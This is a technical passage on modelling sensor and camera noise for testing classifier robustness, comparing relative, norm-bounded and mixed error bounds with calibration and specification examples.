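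An offset can even cover the whole image. A camera's "black level" is the value it records without light, and software subtracts it from every pixel. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* that the right value depends mostly on the ISO but also on exposure time and sensor temperature, so the value stored in the image file can be wrong. An error of 2 electrons changes a reading of 10,000 electrons by 0.02% and a reading of 10 by 20%. In a dim scene, the camera may then brighten the image a hundredfold. White balance, the step that makes grey surfaces look grey, usually multiplies red and blue by more than green, so the same small offset turns black areas purple.

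Mohammadi and colleagues added random offsets to the images they used to train a noise-removal network, which weakened the tint but did not remove it. A separate network that first estimated the offset worked better, as one would expect for an error that is identical in every pixel.

They also found a colour error in the reference images of SIDD, a widely used collection of noisy photographs paired with supposedly clean ones. Researchers who compute noise by subtracting the reference image from the noisy one would miss any offset that both share.

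Clipping at black has a similar effect. A pixel that receives no light should read zero on average, with read noise scattering its values above and below zero. If the camera replaces every negative value with zero, the average rises to 1.2 electrons for a read noise of 3 electrons. Averaging more frames reduces the scatter but does not remove this bias.

### What the camera's software does to the noise

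At this stage, each pixel has one number. A processor later converts these numbers into three colour values per pixel, and this processing changes the noise as well as the picture.

The sensor cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), half of the pixels usually measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Demosaicing fills in the missing values from nearby pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimates. If the processor sets a missing red value to the average of two red neighbours, the estimate has 71% as much noise as each neighbour, but its noise is correlated with theirs. Crosstalk, the leakage of light or charge between neighbouring pixels, also correlates their noise.

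Denoising comes next, or sometimes earlier. It smooths random variation and is meant to keep edges and texture, according to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025). The amount of noise left depends on what is in the picture.

While calibrating an iPhone 11 Pro for *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) found that the phone smoothed uniform areas before saving its raw files, which are supposed to hold the sensor's output almost untouched. They had photographed plain boards outdoors to measure the phone's noise. At high ISO the noise stopped rising, which is physically impossible for unprocessed sensor output. Photographs of textured scenes at the same settings contained a lot of noise that was missing from the photographs of the boards. Their app could not switch the smoothing off.

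Repeated photographs of a plain wall would therefore understate this phone's random variation. At ISO 3200 the measured variances still lay almost perfectly on the straight line that the shot-noise formula predicts, so the good statistical fit did not reveal the problem. The same method mostly worked well on two Sony cameras.

Tone mapping then applies the sRGB curve, which stretches noise in dark areas and compresses it in bright ones. The next table shows the effect for a camera with a read noise of 3 electrons, first in good light and then with a hundredth of the light and a hundred times the gain. In good light, 10,000 electrons give the top stored value of 255.

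| Surface brightness | Good light: electrons | Good light: stored value | Dim light: electrons | Dim light: stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10,000 | 255 ± 1.1 | 100 | 255 ± 12 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 89 ± 1.4 | 10 | 89 ± 19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 25 ± 1.7 | 1 | mostly noise |

The figures after ± are standard deviations before clipping. In the bottom right case, over a third of the readings fall below zero, and the camera clips them to black.

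Compression is the last step. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) notes that lossy compression usually removes some noise as a side effect, because it stores the finest detail least precisely. Compression also adds errors. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) identifies it as a frequent cause of noise that neighbouring pixels share.

### Why Gaussian noise on a finished image is a poor copy

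The easiest way to test a classifier against sensor noise is to add independent Gaussian noise to each colour value of a finished 8-bit photograph. At least in good light, this method has worse problems than the size of the noise. In the left half of the table, the noise differs by only about half between the brightest and darkest surfaces, so a single standard deviation of 1.4 levels would be fairly close. In dim light, a single value fits much less well and does not reproduce the clipping in the shadows.

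The assumption that noise is independent from pixel to pixel is harder to defend. If a network averages a block of 8 by 8 pixels, as its early layers roughly do, independent noise shrinks eightfold, but noise that the whole block shares, such as a compression error or a black-level offset, doesn't shrink. A network could therefore tolerate strong artificial grain and still fail on a much weaker blotch or tint. The EMVA standard assumes independent noise too, and it excludes cameras whose output has gone through demosaicing, denoising or sharpening. *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) adds that nonlinear processing steps act on the image and its noise together, which makes noise harder to model in finished images than in raw ones.

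Wei and colleagues measured how the choice of noise model affects noise removal, not classification. They trained the same network on increasingly realistic artificial noise and tested it on real photographs taken in very little light. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. In the darkest group, with a three-hundredth of the reference image's light, training with Gaussian noise alone gave 31.0 decibels. Adding shot noise with its true Poisson distribution raised the score to 33.4, giving the read noise heavier tails raised it to 35.7, and including row offsets and rounding raised it to 36.3. Training on real pairs of dark and bright photographs also gave 36.3. The fullest model beat the simplest by 5.3 decibels in this group and by 3.2 decibels in photographs with a hundredth of the light.

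These were raw images, so even the simplest model in the comparison didn't have to account for the damage that later processing does. The results show that a network can depend on details of the noise that a bell curve doesn't capture, but not that a classifier would make more mistakes on one kind of noise than on another.

Better simulations add the noise earlier in the imaging chain. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes a benchmark that adds shot, read and rounding noise to raw images, along with the black lines and white dots of an ageing sensor. In *LiteKD-Net*, Zhou (2026) starts with finished photographs, approximately reverses the tone curve, and adds noise in linear light. Zhou then mixes a small part of each pixel into its eight neighbours to imitate crosstalk, and reapplies the curve. Zhou acknowledges that this leaves out demosaicing, white balance and the camera's own processing.

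### Fog and sensor noise together

Fog shrinks contrast by the transmission $t$ but does not make the camera's noise smaller. With $\xi$ for that noise, the haze formula becomes

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1-t) + \xi$$

Software that reverses the formula to remove the fog therefore gets

$$\frac{I - B(1-t)}{t} = J + \frac{\xi}{t}$$

Dividing by the transmission $t$ restores $J$ but also multiplies the noise's standard deviation by $1/t$. When $t$ is 0.2, the corrected picture has five times the noise.

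*PhysDNet* derives this result and tests it on 300 frames from a driving dataset, with artificial haze and Gaussian noise of about 1% of full scale. The squared error of the corrected images grew as $1/t^2$ over two orders of magnitude. Because the haze and noise were both constructed to follow the formula, the test is stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the result holds in real fog.

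Treating $\xi$ as constant understates the noise on dark objects, because airlight adds shot noise. For example, a camera that records full brightness as 10,000 electrons, with a read noise of 3, collects 1,000 electrons from a surface of brightness 0.10 in clear air, with a noise of 32, or 3.2%. In fog with an airlight of 0.8 and a transmission of 0.2, the pixel collects 200 electrons from the surface and 6,400 from the fog, and the noise on the total is 81. Software can subtract the average 6,400, but not its random variation. Dividing by 0.2 restores the surface reading to 1,000 but raises the noise to about 406, or 41%, nearly thirteen times the noise in clear air. The noise grows by exactly the factor of five that a constant $\xi$ implies only when the surface is as bright as the airlight.

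An error in $t$ can change the result more than the noise does. If the software uses a transmission of 0.22 when the true value is 0.20, it calculates a brightness of 0.164 for the same surface, which is 64% too high. Averaging frames would reduce the 41% noise but not this 64% error.

Leaving the fog in the picture avoids the amplification but doesn't restore the lost detail. In clear air, a second surface of brightness 0.12 next to the first would differ from it by 200 electrons, about six times the noise in one pixel. Fog reduces that difference to 40 electrons, which is half the noise. Averaging about 160 foggy frames would separate the surfaces as well as a single clear frame does, but a moving car doesn't get that many frames of an unchanged scene. Rounding adds to the loss, since the surfaces are 8 levels apart in the clear 8-bit image and about half a level apart in the foggy one.

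The network in *PhysDNet* outputs a learned restoration instead of the direct inversion, and the amplified noise does not carry over into that output. Such a network can suppress noise because it has learned what clear scenes usually look like. But where the fog has left too little signal, the restored detail is a guess based on the training images.

### Sensors that report one value at a time

Thermometers, pressure gauges, gas detectors, motion sensors and many medical instruments usually do not count photons, but their electronics add random noise in much the same way. A classifier that uses them often has only a handful of inputs, so there are no neighbouring readings to offset a bad one. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

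An offset $b$ and a gain error $g$ turn a true value $x$ into $(1+g)x + b$, so the relative error is

$$g + \frac{b}{x}$$

A gain error is the same percentage of every reading, while an offset is a larger percentage of small readings. If a blood-pressure monitor reads 4 millimetres of mercury too high, the error is 3% at 120 and 8% at 50. A test that applies the same percentage error to every input therefore represents gain error well but offset poorly.

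Either term can drift. Many gas detectors use cells that produce a current through a chemical reaction and lose sensitivity as they age. A cell that loses 2% of its sensitivity each month reads about a fifth too low after a year, at all concentrations. If its zero point has also moved, the relative error is larger at low concentrations.

Motion sensors add a complication, because software often sums their readings over time. An accelerometer with a constant offset $b$ produces a position error of

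$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,T^2$$

after $T$ seconds. An offset of 0.01 metres per second squared is a thousandth of gravity, and few people would worry about it in a single reading. After a minute it has moved the estimated position by 18 metres, even if the vehicle has not moved. A classifier that uses the estimated position can therefore receive a large error from a sensor whose individual readings are nearly right.

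Resolution is the smallest change that an instrument can report. Like the camera's converter, a gas detector with steps of 1 part per million can be wrong by up to half a step. This error of 0.5 parts per million is 1% of a reading of 50 but 25% of a reading of 2. Rounding can shift neighbouring readings in opposite directions, unlike an offset, which shifts every reading the same way.

Some sensors also respond to things they are not supposed to measure, which engineers call cross-sensitivity. Many carbon monoxide detectors, for example, react to hydrogen. If a detector responds a fifth as strongly to hydrogen as to carbon monoxide, 50 parts per million of hydrogen adds 10 parts per million to the reading, whether the true carbon monoxide level is 100 or zero. When the true level is zero, the error cannot be expressed as a percentage of it.

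Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate how much of a patient's haemoglobin carries oxygen, have a dangerous version of this fault. They shine red and infrared light through a finger, and haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide absorbs red light much as oxygen-carrying haemoglobin does. A patient with carbon monoxide poisoning can therefore have a nearly normal reading. The error grows with the amount of carbon monoxide, which the instrument doesn't report. Adding random noise to the oxygen reading would be a poor way to test a classifier for this fault, because the error almost always makes the patient seem better oxygenated than they are.

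Timing errors depend on how fast the measured quantity is changing. A thermometer with a response time of 5 seconds lags behind a rising temperature, and if the air warms steadily by 0.2 °C per second, it ends up reading 1 °C too low. A wrong time stamp has the same effect on a sensor that responds instantly. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a distance stamped 50 milliseconds late is wrong by 3% for a stationary object 50 metres ahead and by 15% for one 10 metres ahead. Both errors vanish when the measured quantity is constant, so a bench test with steady inputs will not find them.

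Connection or software failures cause dropped samples more often than sensor failures do. The size of the error depends on what the software puts in the gap. Filling it with a zero gives an error of −100%. Repeating the last value is harmless if the quantity changes slowly but can be badly wrong otherwise. Closing the gap shifts every later sample in time. In a heart monitor that times the interval between beats, one missed beat turns two intervals of 0.8 seconds into one of 1.6, and the calculated heart rate falls from 75 to about 38 beats per minute, a change that no small percentage of noise on the original reading would produce.

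## The relative noise model and its limits

Before testing a classifier against noise, an engineer has to decide which changes to its inputs the test will allow. In a doctoral dissertation at TU Wien, Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, proposes that each input may change by a stated percentage of its own value:

$$\Delta x_i = 0.01\,\varepsilon\,x_i$$

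Here $x_i$ is the raw value of input $i$, $\Delta x_i$ is the change, and ε is the percentage.

The formula has a single ε, but Naseer's test procedure picks a separate whole-number percentage for each input, from a range such as −5 to +5. One reading can therefore rise by 5% while the next falls by 3%. The software adds these changes to the raw readings, normalises the result with the training mean and standard deviation, and runs the network. If the predicted class changes, the software records the percentages.

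The factor 0.01 only converts ε from a percentage into a fraction, although Naseer writes that it keeps the noise much smaller than the input. An ε of 40, which she also tested, changes a reading by 40%, and an ε of 300 could quadruple it. Whether the noise is small depends on ε, and the formula provides no basis for choosing its value.

Percentage noise also makes sense only for quantities. A symptom category coded as 3 can be recorded wrongly, but 1% noise would change it to 3.03, which isn't a valid code. In a heart-disease dataset that Naseer used, 4 of the 13 inputs are continuous and the rest are discrete. She added noise only to the continuous ones because she considered real noise much more likely to affect them.

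### One limit for every input

Most formal work on classifiers instead limits a norm of the change after normalisation. A norm measures the overall size of a list of changes. If two inputs change by 3 and 4, the L1 norm is their sum, 7. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, 5, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. An L∞ limit of $r$ lets every input change by up to $r$ at once, so it allows every change that an L1 or L2 limit of the same size allows, and more.

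The first of Naseer's two arguments against this practice is that noise acts on raw readings, while adding it after normalisation assumes that the raw readings were clean. She is right about the order, but it matters less than it seems because normalisation is a fixed linear step. Every change to a raw reading therefore has an exact counterpart in the normalised one, and the two models differ only in how much change they allow each input.

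Her other argument is that when inputs have different ranges, the same norm limit means different physical noise for each. In her example, a normalised change of 0.01 would mean 100 units for a reading of 10,000 and 1 unit for a reading of 100. She suggests that the first may be unrealistic and the second quite likely. The argument is good, but her example is a poor one because 1% relative noise would produce the same amounts.

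The models give very different results when a reading is far below the top of its range. Suppose software rescales an input from a range of 0 to 10,000 to a range of 0 to 1. A normalised change of 0.01 is then 100 units at any reading, which is 1% of a reading of 10,000 but 100% of a reading of 100. Relative noise of 1% would change the reading of 100 by 1 unit.

Security researchers have made a similar objection to uniform limits. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, argue that such limits allow unrealistic changes when inputs differ in scale and depend on one another, as age and number of dependents do in a credit application. They replace the limit $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ on the list of changes δ with

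$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where the matrix Ω can give each input its own weight. They trained networks to detect malware, credit risk and spam. Networks trained on weighted changes resisted attacks better than networks trained on uniform changes of about the same average size. Several of their weightings reflect how much an input matters to the label, which is useful against an attacker but has no connection with how accurately anyone measured that input.

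Relative noise is a weighted L∞ limit, in which each change is divided by $|x_i|$ and the largest result may not exceed ε/100. *UnbiasedNets* (2023), by Naseer and three colleagues, describes noise tolerance as the largest L∞ ball around an input in which the class stays correct. For relative noise, the region in raw units is a box that is wide for large readings and narrow for small ones. Verification software that accepts a lower and an upper limit for each input can check such a box without new theory.

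### What normalisation does to a percentage

With $m$ for the training mean and $s$ for the training standard deviation of an input, the normalised value is $z = (x-m)/s$. If noise changes $x$ to $x(1 + \varepsilon/100)$, the mean cancels and $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \frac{\varepsilon}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{s}$$

Two inputs can have the same standard deviation of 10 but different means, such as 1,000 and 10. For a typical reading, 1% noise is then 10 units (one standard deviation) on the first input and 0.1 units (0.01 standard deviations) on the second. The same percentage changes the network's first input a hundred times as much as its second.

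The first input resembles air pressure in hectopascals, which averages a little over 1,000 at sea level and in many places varies by about 10. A 1% error is also about 10 hectopascals, so a barometer with that error would be nearly useless for forecasting. Healthy blood sodium runs from about 135 to 145 millimoles per litre, so a 5% error could move a healthy patient's reading from 140 to 133 or 147, outside the normal range. Relative noise does the most damage to inputs like these, whose information lies in small variations around a large value.

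A norm limit has the opposite bias. An L∞ limit of $r$ on normalised inputs lets each raw input change by up to $rs$ units. Allowing 1% noise on the input with a mean of 1,000 requires $r = 1$, which also lets the other input change by 10 units, or 100% of its typical value.

Naseer compared the two models on a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. Relative noise of up to 11% changed none of the network's correct answers, but its tolerance to norm-limited noise was below 0.01, the smallest step in the analysis. She suggests that the norm-limited noise may have been unrealistically large for some inputs.

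By the formula for Δz, relative noise of 11% becomes $0.11\,x/s$ after normalisation, which is more than 0.01 unless the reading $x$ is below about $s/11$. Assuming that both tests normalised the inputs in the same way, and leaving aside the step size, the network could pass the first test and fail the second only if the failures involved at least one reading that low. Relative noise barely changes such a reading, so the result favours the relative model only if gene measurements are that precise at low levels.

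The models agree much better when software takes the logarithm of each reading first, because

$$\ln\!\big(x(1+\varepsilon/100)\big) = \ln x + \ln(1+\varepsilon/100)$$

and every reading then shifts by the same amount, whatever its size. Modellers in biology commonly treat multiplicative errors in this way, according to *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*. Dividing by each input's standard deviation still makes the shifts unequal between inputs, but no longer between high and low readings of the same input.

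### Which errors grow with the reading

Naseer calls relative noise the more realistic model. The table compares it with the main physical sources, each scaled to give an error of 10 units at a reading of 1,000. The fog row assumes an airlight of 8,000 units and a very thin haze that replaces 0.14% of the light. The shot noise row assumes a camera that collects ten electrons per unit. Both noise rows give one standard deviation.

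| Source | Error grows with | At 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain error | $x$ | 1 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Shot noise | $\sqrt{x}$ | 3.2 (3.2%) | 10 (1%) | 32 (0.3%) |
| Read noise or offset | constant | 10 (10%) | 10 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Fog | $B - x$ | +11 (11%) | +10 (1%) | −3 (0.03%) |

Only gain error fits the model exactly. If an offset causes a 1% error at a reading of 1,000, assuming 1% at every reading would understate the error tenfold at 100 and overstate it tenfold at 10,000.

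The relative noise model allows no noise at a reading of zero. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, relative noise can change the strokes but never the background, whereas the haze in the earlier worked example would raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.08. A stationary gyroscope, which measures rate of rotation, should read almost exactly zero. Relative noise would hardly change that reading, even though gyroscopes commonly have a constant offset.

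The size of the noise also depends on the unit. One percent of 20 °C is 0.2 degrees, but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is 2.9 degrees. After normalisation, the network receives the same input on either scale, because the temperature is the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Two engineers could therefore run the same network on the same normalised data and report different tolerances. If an error of half a degree at 20 °C is just enough to change the class, the tolerance is 2.5% in Celsius and 0.17% in kelvin. Norm-limited noise applied after normalisation doesn't have this problem. Percentages avoid it only for quantities with a natural zero, such as mass, distance or a count of electrons.

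### Adding a constant term

A simple repair gives each input a constant allowance as well as a proportional one:

$$|\Delta x_i| \le a_i + b_i\,|x_i|$$

The constant $a_i$ covers offset, rounding and read noise, and $b_i$ covers gain error. Engineers can take both from calibration tests or data sheets. A thermometer with an $a$ of 0.3 °C and a $b$ of 0.5% could be off by up to 0.3 degrees at 0 °C, 0.4 at 20 °C and 0.8 at 100 °C. The percentage applies to the reading in Celsius, so anyone who converts the readings to kelvin has to convert the limit too.

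Both earlier models are special cases of this mixed bound. Setting every $a_i$ to zero and every $b_i$ to ε/100 gives relative noise. Setting every $b_i$ to zero and each $a_i$ to $r$ times that input's standard deviation gives an L∞ limit of $r$ on the normalised inputs.

It can also cover shot noise, though not tightly. A square root curves downwards, so it lies below any straight line that touches it:

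$$\sqrt{x} \le \frac{\sqrt{c}}{2} + \frac{x}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

The line touches the curve at $x = c$. If $c$ is 1,000 electrons, $a$ is 15.8 electrons and $b$ is 1.58%. The line then gives 17.4 electrons at a signal of 100, where the standard deviation is 10, and 174 at a signal of 10,000, where it is 100. Between those two signals, the line overestimates the standard deviation by at most 74%. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by three covers three standard deviations.

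Biologists needed to add a constant term to the noise model for gene-expression data, the kind the leukaemia network uses. In gene-expression arrays, the spread of repeated measurements is roughly proportional to a gene's activity, but *Testing for Differentially-Expressed MicroRNAs with Errors-in-Variables Nonparametric Regression* points out that this cannot hold for genes that are switched off, because their measurements vary too. *Robust and efficient parameter estimation in dynamic models of biological systems* cites work that found both constant and proportional error in such arrays, and similar conclusions for a common method of measuring proteins. *Fusing metabolomics data sets with heterogeneous measurement errors* uses the same combination for the small molecules in a sample, with an error variance that is constant at low intensities and grows above a cut-off.

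Relative noise alone therefore probably understates the error on weakly active genes, and the leukaemia network's failures under norm-limited noise appear to involve such low readings. Adding a constant term to the 11% could only lower the network's tolerance or leave it unchanged, because the larger box of noisy inputs would contain the original one.

*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) starts from the network instead and computes a separate limit for each input within which the class provably stays the same. If every $a_i + b_i|x_i|$ fits inside the matching limit, the instruments' errors cannot change the class. If one doesn't fit, the test is inconclusive, because a box of another shape might also be safe. The limits for different images had similar shapes when the network was the same, so some inputs were consistently more robust than others.

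### Bounded noise and random noise

A bound limits which changes can happen but gives no probabilities. A test against bounded noise searches for any combination of changes within the limits that alters the class, and if none exists, it guarantees that noise within those limits cannot alter the class. A test against random noise needs a probability distribution and produces an error rate. Naseer used relative noise in both ways, first to find the largest safe range and later, with different software, to calculate the probability of a correct answer within a given range.

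*Identifying Vessel Branching from Fluid Stresses on Microscopic Robots* (Hogg, 2020) used the random version. The paper simulates robots two micrometres wide drifting through capillaries, and a classifier uses three inputs to decide whether the vessel is branching. Without noise, the area under the curve of true against false positives was 98.6%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Hogg then multiplied each input by a random factor, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and averaged the results over 100 noisy versions of the test data. Performance changed little with noise of up to about 10%.

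Hogg's 10% and the leukaemia network's 11% mean different things. Hogg's figure is a standard deviation, so almost a third of the errors on any one input are larger than that, and in about two thirds of cases at least one of the three inputs is off by more than 10%. But Hogg's result is about average performance, which can stay nearly the same while some individual answers change, and the 11% result does not allow such changes.

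Engineers often bound random noise by cutting it off at three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of errors on a single input value if the noise is normal. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their errors are independent, only about one image in 4,000 would have every error inside that bound. At five standard deviations, about 99.8% of images would.

The random counterpart of the mixed bound has two error terms. *Challenges for MicroRNA Microarray Data Analysis* gives it for gene activity as

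$$y = \alpha + \mu e^{\eta} + \omega$$

where $y$ is the reading, $\mu$ the true level, $\alpha$ the average background, and $\eta$ and $\omega$ are independent normal errors with mean zero. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mu^2 S^2 + \sigma_\omega^2, \qquad S^2 = e^{\sigma_\eta^2}\big(e^{\sigma_\eta^2} - 1\big)$$

If $S$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_\omega$ is 20 units (illustrative values), the standard deviation is 20 at a true level of zero, 22 at 100 and 102 at 1,000. The constant term accounts for most of the noise at low levels and has little effect at high levels.

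The choice between bounded and random noise can change a result far more than the choice of formula. For one network with two hidden layers, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) lists a noise level of 0.022 for the worst case. Its level for random noise is 0.498, more than 22 times as high, even at the strictest of its three probability settings. Both numbers are levels of noise that a method could prove the network tolerates, so part of the gap may come from a weak worst-case proof.

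### Errors that inputs share

Many real errors affect several inputs together. If a camera's gain is 1% too high, every pixel reads 1% too high. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* handles this by splitting multiplicative error into a part that belongs to one measurement and a part that two measurements share. For two true values $x_0$ and $y_0$, in the case where the shared error has the same sign in both,

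$$x = x_0(1 + u_x + c), \qquad y = y_0(1 + u_y + c)$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the separate errors and $c$ is the shared one.

Whether a shared error matters more than independent errors depends on how the classifier combines its inputs. If it adds 100 equal readings, a shared error of 1% changes the total by 1%, while independent random errors of 1% typically change it by 0.1%. If it divides one reading by another, as a pulse oximeter does with its red and infrared signals, a shared error cancels, while independent errors of 1% typically change the ratio by about 1.4%.

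A random test that draws each input's percentage independently will almost never produce the shared pattern, in which all inputs are off by the same percentage. Hogg notes this limit and gives the example of a robot whose clock runs at the wrong speed, so that it compares measurements 15 milliseconds apart using a classifier trained on a gap of 10. A search over bounded noise includes the shared pattern, but it also includes vast numbers of patterns that no instrument produces, so it can reject a network for a failure that would never occur.

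This problem is severe for fog. With $a$ at 0.08 and $b$ at 0.1, the mixed bound can contain a haze that replaces 10% of the light under an airlight of 0.8. But the bound then lets the 3,072 values in the small colour image increase or decrease independently, although an even haze over a flat scene has only one unknown, its density.

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies the haze formula with a single unknown density, $h = 1-t$, across the whole image, regardless of distance. Verification software then finds the smallest $h$ that changes the predicted class.

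They compared this with an ordinary L∞ limit on two small networks that read speed-limit signs. For one image, the first network failed after a change of 0.002 of full scale, which is half of one level in an 8-bit file, and the second failed at 0.006. But the first network withstood more haze, failing at an $h$ of 0.623, compared with 0.525 for the second. For another image, both networks failed at 0.002 under the L∞ limit, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other.

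Paterson and colleagues ran this comparison on 30 images of one class and printed some of the results. The two networks were only 82% and 85% accurate on clean images. The comparison shows that the two rankings can disagree, but it is too small to estimate how often they do.

Erdemir and colleagues offer a compromise for errors that are correlated but don't follow a known formula. They choose Ω so that the limit becomes a Mahalanobis distance,

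$$\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta} \le \epsilon$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. This allows larger changes in directions in which the inputs usually vary together. For measurement noise, Σ should instead be the covariance of the errors, because two inputs can be closely related in the population while two separate instruments measure them with unrelated errors.

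## Establishing realistic noise magnitudes

The mixed bound requires two numbers for every input, and a covariance matrix for 100 inputs requires 5,050. Engineers can estimate these numbers by calibrating the instrument, reading its specification, comparing it with a better instrument in the field or, for fog and haze, looking up weather records. Each method misses part of the error, so most systems need more than one.

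### Calibrating a camera

One experiment measures both the gain and the read noise of a camera. Suppose the camera photographs a steady, even light. If its mean output is $\mu$ and its mean output in the dark is $\mu_0$, then $N$ electrons have raised the output by $\mu - \mu_0 = KN$, where $K$ is the gain. Putting this into the earlier formula for the variance gives

$$\sigma_y^2 = K(\mu - \mu_0) + K^2r^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

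A plot of variance against mean is therefore a straight line. Its slope is the gain, and its height at zero light, minus the 1/12 for rounding, gives the read noise $r$.

EMVA asks testers to use at least 50 brightness levels and to take two frames at each level, plus two dark frames for each exposure time. Subtracting one frame from the other cancels the fixed differences between pixels. The variance of the subtracted image is twice the random variance of a single frame, because both frames contribute noise. Two frames are enough because a sensor has so many pixels. With a million pixels, the estimated variance has a statistical error of only about 0.14%. The tester can also use the same two frames to measure the fixed differences, by multiplying each pixel's deviation from the mean in one frame by its deviation in the other and averaging over all pixels. This leaves only the variation common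 to both frames.

The tester fits the line to the lowest 70% of the range to avoid the bright values where clipping starts to reduce the variance. If the slope of the curve at individual points differs from the overall slope by 3% or more on average, the camera is not linear enough for this method.

Baumer, a camera manufacturer, tested one of its 10-bit cameras this way in 2017. The gain was 0.098 steps per electron and the variance in the dark was 2.42. Subtracting 1/12 leaves 2.34, whose square root is 1.53 steps, or 15.7 electrons. Dark values also varied between pixels, with a spread of 17.1 electrons. Based on these figures, random noise is about 1% of the signal at 900 steps above dark and 18% at 10 steps, or 25% with the spread between pixels included.

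Another camera of the same model may be noisier. EMVA lets manufacturers publish typical values, values for one camera or guaranteed limits, as long as they state which. A typical value is a poor upper bound because many cameras of that model will exceed it. Nearly all the tests also take place at one temperature, so a camera behind a windscreen in summer needs its own dark frames.

Many cameras also process their output before anyone can measure it. In *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, Jaehne writes that a simple linear model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras. EMVA therefore has a second version of its standard, which uses essentially the same measurements but does not require a linear response or raw data.

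Phones are a hard case. Bhatt and Kaiser, whose iPhone smoothed their pictures of plain boards, corrected the calibration with photographs of textured scenes, where the phone left the noise in. They assumed that the slope $a$ of the noise line follows a power law,

$$a = k \cdot \text{ISO}^m$$

and fitted $k$ and $m$ for each colour channel to two ISO settings in the middle of the range. A curve with two constants passes exactly through any two points, so the good fit is no evidence that the curve holds at other settings. That evidence has to come from comparing the simulated noise with real photographs.

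To measure the noise that remains in the dark, they put each camera in a black pouch inside a sealed box and took ten one-second frames at every ISO setting. On the iPhone, adding one of these dark frames to a clean picture gave more realistic noise than drawing read noise from a normal distribution, but on the Sony cameras it made no measurable difference.

### Reading a specification

Many instruments come with a limit that adds a percentage of the reading to a percentage of full scale, which is the mixed bound in different notation. Take a sensor with a range of 0 to 100 and a stated accuracy of ±(0.5% of reading + 0.1% of full scale):

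| Reading | 0.5% of reading | 0.1% of full scale | Total | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 10.5% |

A seller could truthfully describe this sensor as accurate to 0.6%, but only at the top of its range. The relative error at a given reading also depends on the sensor's range. If the same specification applied to a sensor with a range of 0 to 1,000, the constant part of the error would be 1 unit, and the total error at a reading of 5 would be 20.5%.

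The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of a digital voltmeter whose accuracy on its 1-volt range is 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range. At 0.93 volts the error limit is 15 microvolts, or 0.0016% of the reading. At 0.01 volts it would be 2.1 microvolts, or 0.021% of the reading, which is 13 times as large in relative terms. The limit applies between one and two years after calibration, so an engineer also has to know when the voltmeter was last calibrated.

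The symbol ± has no fixed meaning. One calibration certificate in the guide states the uncertainty of a one-kilogram weight as 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", and another states the uncertainty of a resistor as an interval with 99% confidence. JCGM gives a conversion for each common case. Applied to a limit of ±1%, they are:

| What "±1%" means | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
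| Half of the errors are smaller (normal distribution) | 1.48% |
| About two thirds are smaller (normal) | 1% |
| No error is larger, and all smaller ones are equally likely | 0.58% |
| 95% are smaller (normal) | 0.51% |
| 99% are smaller (normal) | 0.39% |
| The limit is three standard deviations (normal) | 0.33% |

The largest of these standard deviations is more than four times the smallest. If a data sheet doesn't explain its ±, JCGM advises treating it as a hard limit, with all values inside it equally likely, provided that errors outside it are practically impossible. That is a strong assumption for a cheap sensor.

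### Comparing with a reference in the field

A specification can't cover everything that happens to a sensor during a year on a lamp post. To find out, an engineer can install a more accurate instrument beside it and record the difference $D$ between the two readings over time. A simple model of the difference is

$$D = b + g\,x + \kappa T + e$$

where $x$ is the reference reading, $T$ the time since installation, $b$ the offset, $g$ the gain error, $\kappa$ the drift per month and $e$ whatever remains. A least-squares fit estimates all three constants.

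Suppose the offset is 2 units, the gain error is −3% and the drift is −0.2 units per month (illustrative values). At a true value of 50, the sensor reads 0.5 units too high when new and 1.9 units too low after a year. The average error over the year is −0.7 units, which matches neither value and doesn't show that the error is still growing.

The remainder $e$ includes the reference instrument's own error. If $e$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 units and the reference's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sensor's contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 0.5^2}$, or about 1.41. This subtraction is unreliable when the reference is only slightly better than the sensor.

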